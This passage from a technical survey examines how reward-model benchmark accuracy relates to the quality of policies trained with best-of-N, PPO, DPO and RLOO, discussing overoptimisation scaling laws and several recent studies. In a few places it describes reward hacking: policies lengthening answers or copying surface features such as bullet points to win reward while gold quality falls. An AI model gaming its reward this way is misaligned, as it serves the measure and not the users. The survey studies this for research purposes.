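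How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the rank of the test responses. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results on pairs with a middling chosen response and a poor rejected one, and PPO results on pairs with an excellent chosen response and a middling rejected one. This fits the theory, because stronger optimisation depends more on the order of the best responses.

Public reward models differ in label noise, but also in shortcuts, score scales and training data, so accuracy is probably less predictive when a developer chooses among them.

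### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They built their reward models on Longformer, an encoder for long texts, and varied the models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. They then used these models to train T5 policies with PPO to answer ambiguous factual questions, and scored the policies' answers with separate reward models.

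| Quality scored | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model of middling accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if ten reward models produced equally good policies apart from noise, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten. A correlation between accuracy and policy quality over all the runs would be more convincing than which reward model produced the best policy.

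The judges are also barely more accurate than the best reward models they are supposed to check. If a judge and the most accurate reward model make similar mistakes, the test should favour that model, so shared errors don't explain the paradox, though noise in the judge's scores might.

The rewards, as well as accuracy, changed with the number of steps. On relevance, the reward model behind the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues stopped training the policy when it had moved too far from its starting point, so a difference in reward scale could change the result even if both reward models ranked every response identically. They suggest that overly accurate reward models cause overfitting, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of reward scale and training time. The experiment supports the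 claim that the most accurate checkpoint is not always the best one to use, but it doesn't show that lower accuracy is an advantage. No reward model exceeded 77% accuracy, so the results don't cover higher accuracies.

### Policies ranked by human votes

Frick and colleagues avoided the problem of an unreliable judge by having people compare the trained models. They chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses from the Llama model. They then trained the copy with DPO on pairs in which the highest-scoring response was the chosen one and a response of random rank was the rejected one. Users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the trained copies and a few models without this training.

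| Reward model | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | 1216 |
| Athene, 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 1189 |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 1172 |

Each score has a 95% interval of about ±10 points. The best policy leads the original model by 38 points, so it wins about 55% of comparisons between them. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, brought no measurable improvement.

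Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes was the best predictor of these results, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used each reward model's performance on its weakest prompt categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

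With nine policies, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to overestimate the true value. The negative result for RewardBench is also uncertain, because with nine models any correlation between −0.67 and 0.67 could be due to chance. Even so, the result shows that RewardBench was of little use for choosing among models that already scored well on it.

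### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

To test RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B, on seven tests of mathematics, code, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and general chat. They then used each of 113 reward models to select one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its selected responses was 0.87.

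Factuality was the most predictive domain. The mathematics domain strongly predicted results in mathematics and code. Focus and Ties predicted less, probably because none of the seven tests requires the skills those two domains measure.

The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. With stronger policies, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, most of the 16 responses were more often correct, which left the reward models little to choose between. Even the results on different tests stopped correlating with each other for these policies. For a developer who runs best-of-16 on a strong policy, the correlation is therefore likely to be weaker than 0.87, and the choice of reward model is likely to matter less.

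### PPO and the origin of the reward model

The same benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 different reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, again starting from the supervised fine-tuned version. This starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks.

| Group of reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, trained on prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
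| Tulu base, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base, trained only on the Skywork mix | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The nine reward models in the top row span 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies finish within 1.2 points of each other. The reporting method may account for some of this narrowing. The researchers report the best checkpoint over several settings, so a policy that improved and later deteriorated is scored at its peak.

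The correlation of RewardBench 2 scores with best-of-16 and PPO results depends heavily on which reward models are included. Calculated from all 17 published results, it is 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.72 for PPO. Without the three models trained on flipped labels, it is 0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO. The benchmark can identify very bad reward models, but among the other 14, those with higher scores tended to give worse PPO results, mainly because the Llama-based models had the highest scores.

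Two of the reward models differ only in their base model, and the two base models differ only in their post-training. Both reward models were trained for one pass on the combined Tulu and Skywork mixes, with the same learning rate. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 5 points higher on RewardBench 2 and did better in best-of-16. In PPO, however, it raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5, while the Tulu-based model raised it to 60.4. The gap remained with a weaker KL penalty.

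The cause is unknown. Malik and colleagues found separately that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from their own base model or its relatives. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy to write more like Llama without making its answers better.

An encoder such as ModernBERT never shares its origin with a decoder policy, unless a developer makes the encoder by converting that decoder. A difference in post-training alone can nearly cancel the benefit of PPO, but the effect of origin is untested for encoders. The experiment included only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers complicates the implementation, and this excluded the usual encoders. The effect could be larger for encoders, since they differ from the policy in almost every respect, or smaller, since they write no responses of their own to favour. Chen and colleagues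 trained T5 policies with encoder reward models that had a different tokenizer, so the combination is feasible, but they had no reward model from the policy's own family for comparison.

A reward model that shares its origin with the policy doesn't always improve it either. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B did not improve a policy from the same family, while the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model, from an unrelated family, raised the policy's score by 26 points. They used DPO on selected responses, so the effect of a shared origin may be specific to PPO or to particular models.

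### Overoptimisation

All these outcomes depend on how far the optimisation goes. OpenAI's researchers measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They labelled 100,000 pairs with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they optimised responses against the trained models, using best-of-N or PPO, the gold model's score rose and then fell, while the trained model's score kept rising.

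With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ gives the initial benefit, and $\beta$ gives the rate at which it erodes. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The table illustrates this with invented coefficients for two reward models, both with $\alpha = 1$.

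| N | $d$ | Gold score with $\beta = 0.2$ | Gold score with $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

At N = 16, the two reward models give fairly similar results. At N = 60,000, one retains most of its benefit, while the other has lost nearly all of it. An experiment with light optimisation can therefore miss a difference that matters a great deal under heavy optimisation. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula to results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

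With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing. The gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. In PPO, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence.

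Reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs gave roughly similar gold scores at N = 1,000, whatever their combination of size and data. This result favours held-out metrics, but the researchers call it weak evidence. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the training and test pairs came from the same policy and gold model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and similar methods, which train without an explicit reward model. It measured quality by win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement learning formula also fit those win rates, though a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. Correcting for length did not remove the effect.

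Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the data contain $M$ comparisons, a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, and the divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$, then

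$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit comes from the number of responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data can't identify a good response outside this group, and the best of $2pM$ normal draws is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the average. Once $K$ passes about $\log(pM)$, moving the policy further brings no more gain and may do harm.

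More data therefore helps little under this mathematical model. With $p = 1$, going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 16%. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-logarithm form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The fit is surprisingly good, since a real reward model generalises from one response to similar ones, which the mathematical model excludes.

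### Recent training experiments

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes by using them to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The policy trained with the largest reward model (72 billion parameters) had the highest style-adjusted score on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests. The 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer and longer answers. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores generally produced better policies, but not always, and their susceptibility to exploits such as length mattered more. The choice of reward model changed results on code by less than 1%.

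In a larger experiment, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, to train four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, three times each. ArmoRM was the gold model. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was weak, always below 0.4 and sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. But the pattern was similar with other prompts, another gold model and a GPT model as judge.

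Their explanation is that some ranking errors do no harm and a few help. In a simplified policy, the log-odds of a response grow at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. Suppose an excellent response has reward 1 and probability 0.1%, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 10%, and all others have reward −1. The average reward is −0.82, so the log-odds of the mediocre response initially grow 89 times as fast as those of the excellent one. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre response for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy doesn't get stuck on it and reaches the excellent response sooner.

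Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt, because training would not make such a response more likely. This measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two generative reward models, which write a justification before their verdict. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B have nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, for example). When the same 8-billion-parameter policy was trained with each model, the rewards rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

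The justifications offer a possible reason. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a justification that missed the real difference between the responses, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might prefer a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points, and a policy can learn to produce bullet points without the sympathy. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference justifications and also decided whether the judges' justifications matched them, so the percentages may partly reflect similarity to Gemini. The measure can't be applied to an ordinary reward model, encoder or decoder, because such a model outputs only a score.

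### Why the correlations differ

The table covers the studies that compare several reward models and give a correlation. The two PPO figures for RewardBench 2 were calculated from the published results.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation of accuracy with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, same backbone | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, same backbone | PPO | 0.61 |
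| Frick and colleagues | 9, all strong | DPO on selected responses | 0.77 with their own benchmark, negative with RewardBench |
| Malik and colleagues | 113, weak to strong | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17, three with flipped labels | PPO | 0.72 |
| Malik and colleagues | 14, none with flipped labels | PPO | −0.72 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, weak to strong | RLOO | Below 0.4 |

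Both studies that tested best-of-N and PPO with the same reward models found that accuracy was more closely related to results with best-of-N. With 16 candidates, best-of-N stays close to the original policy, while reinforcement learning moves the policy further from it and also depends on reward variance.

The range of accuracy matters as well. If accuracy and outcome have a linear relation with correlation $r$, and a study includes only reward models whose accuracies spread $u$ times as widely as in the full set, the expected correlation is

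$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.87 drops to 0.51 when the spread of scores is a third as wide, and to 0.33 when it is a fifth as wide. Results from nine strong reward models can therefore look much worse than results from 113 mixed ones even if the two sets of results don't really disagree. A narrow spread can't explain the low figures of Shang and colleagues, who deliberately chose reward models with a wide range of scores. But their models came from different developers, so they could differ in many more ways besides accuracy than the models of Wen and colleagues, which differed mainly in label noise.

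Accuracy also predicts results best when the test prompts resemble those used for optimisation. Wen and colleagues found that best-of-N results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs and at most 0.34 with accuracy on any other category. Under PPO, matching the categories did not consistently help, but replacing test prompts with paraphrases steadily weakened the overall correlation. Frick and colleagues took both their test labels and their final votes from Chatbot Arena users, which probably helped their benchmark to beat RewardBench. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences specific to individual users, likewise reports that its scores track best-of-N and PPO results more closely than those of other benchmarks.
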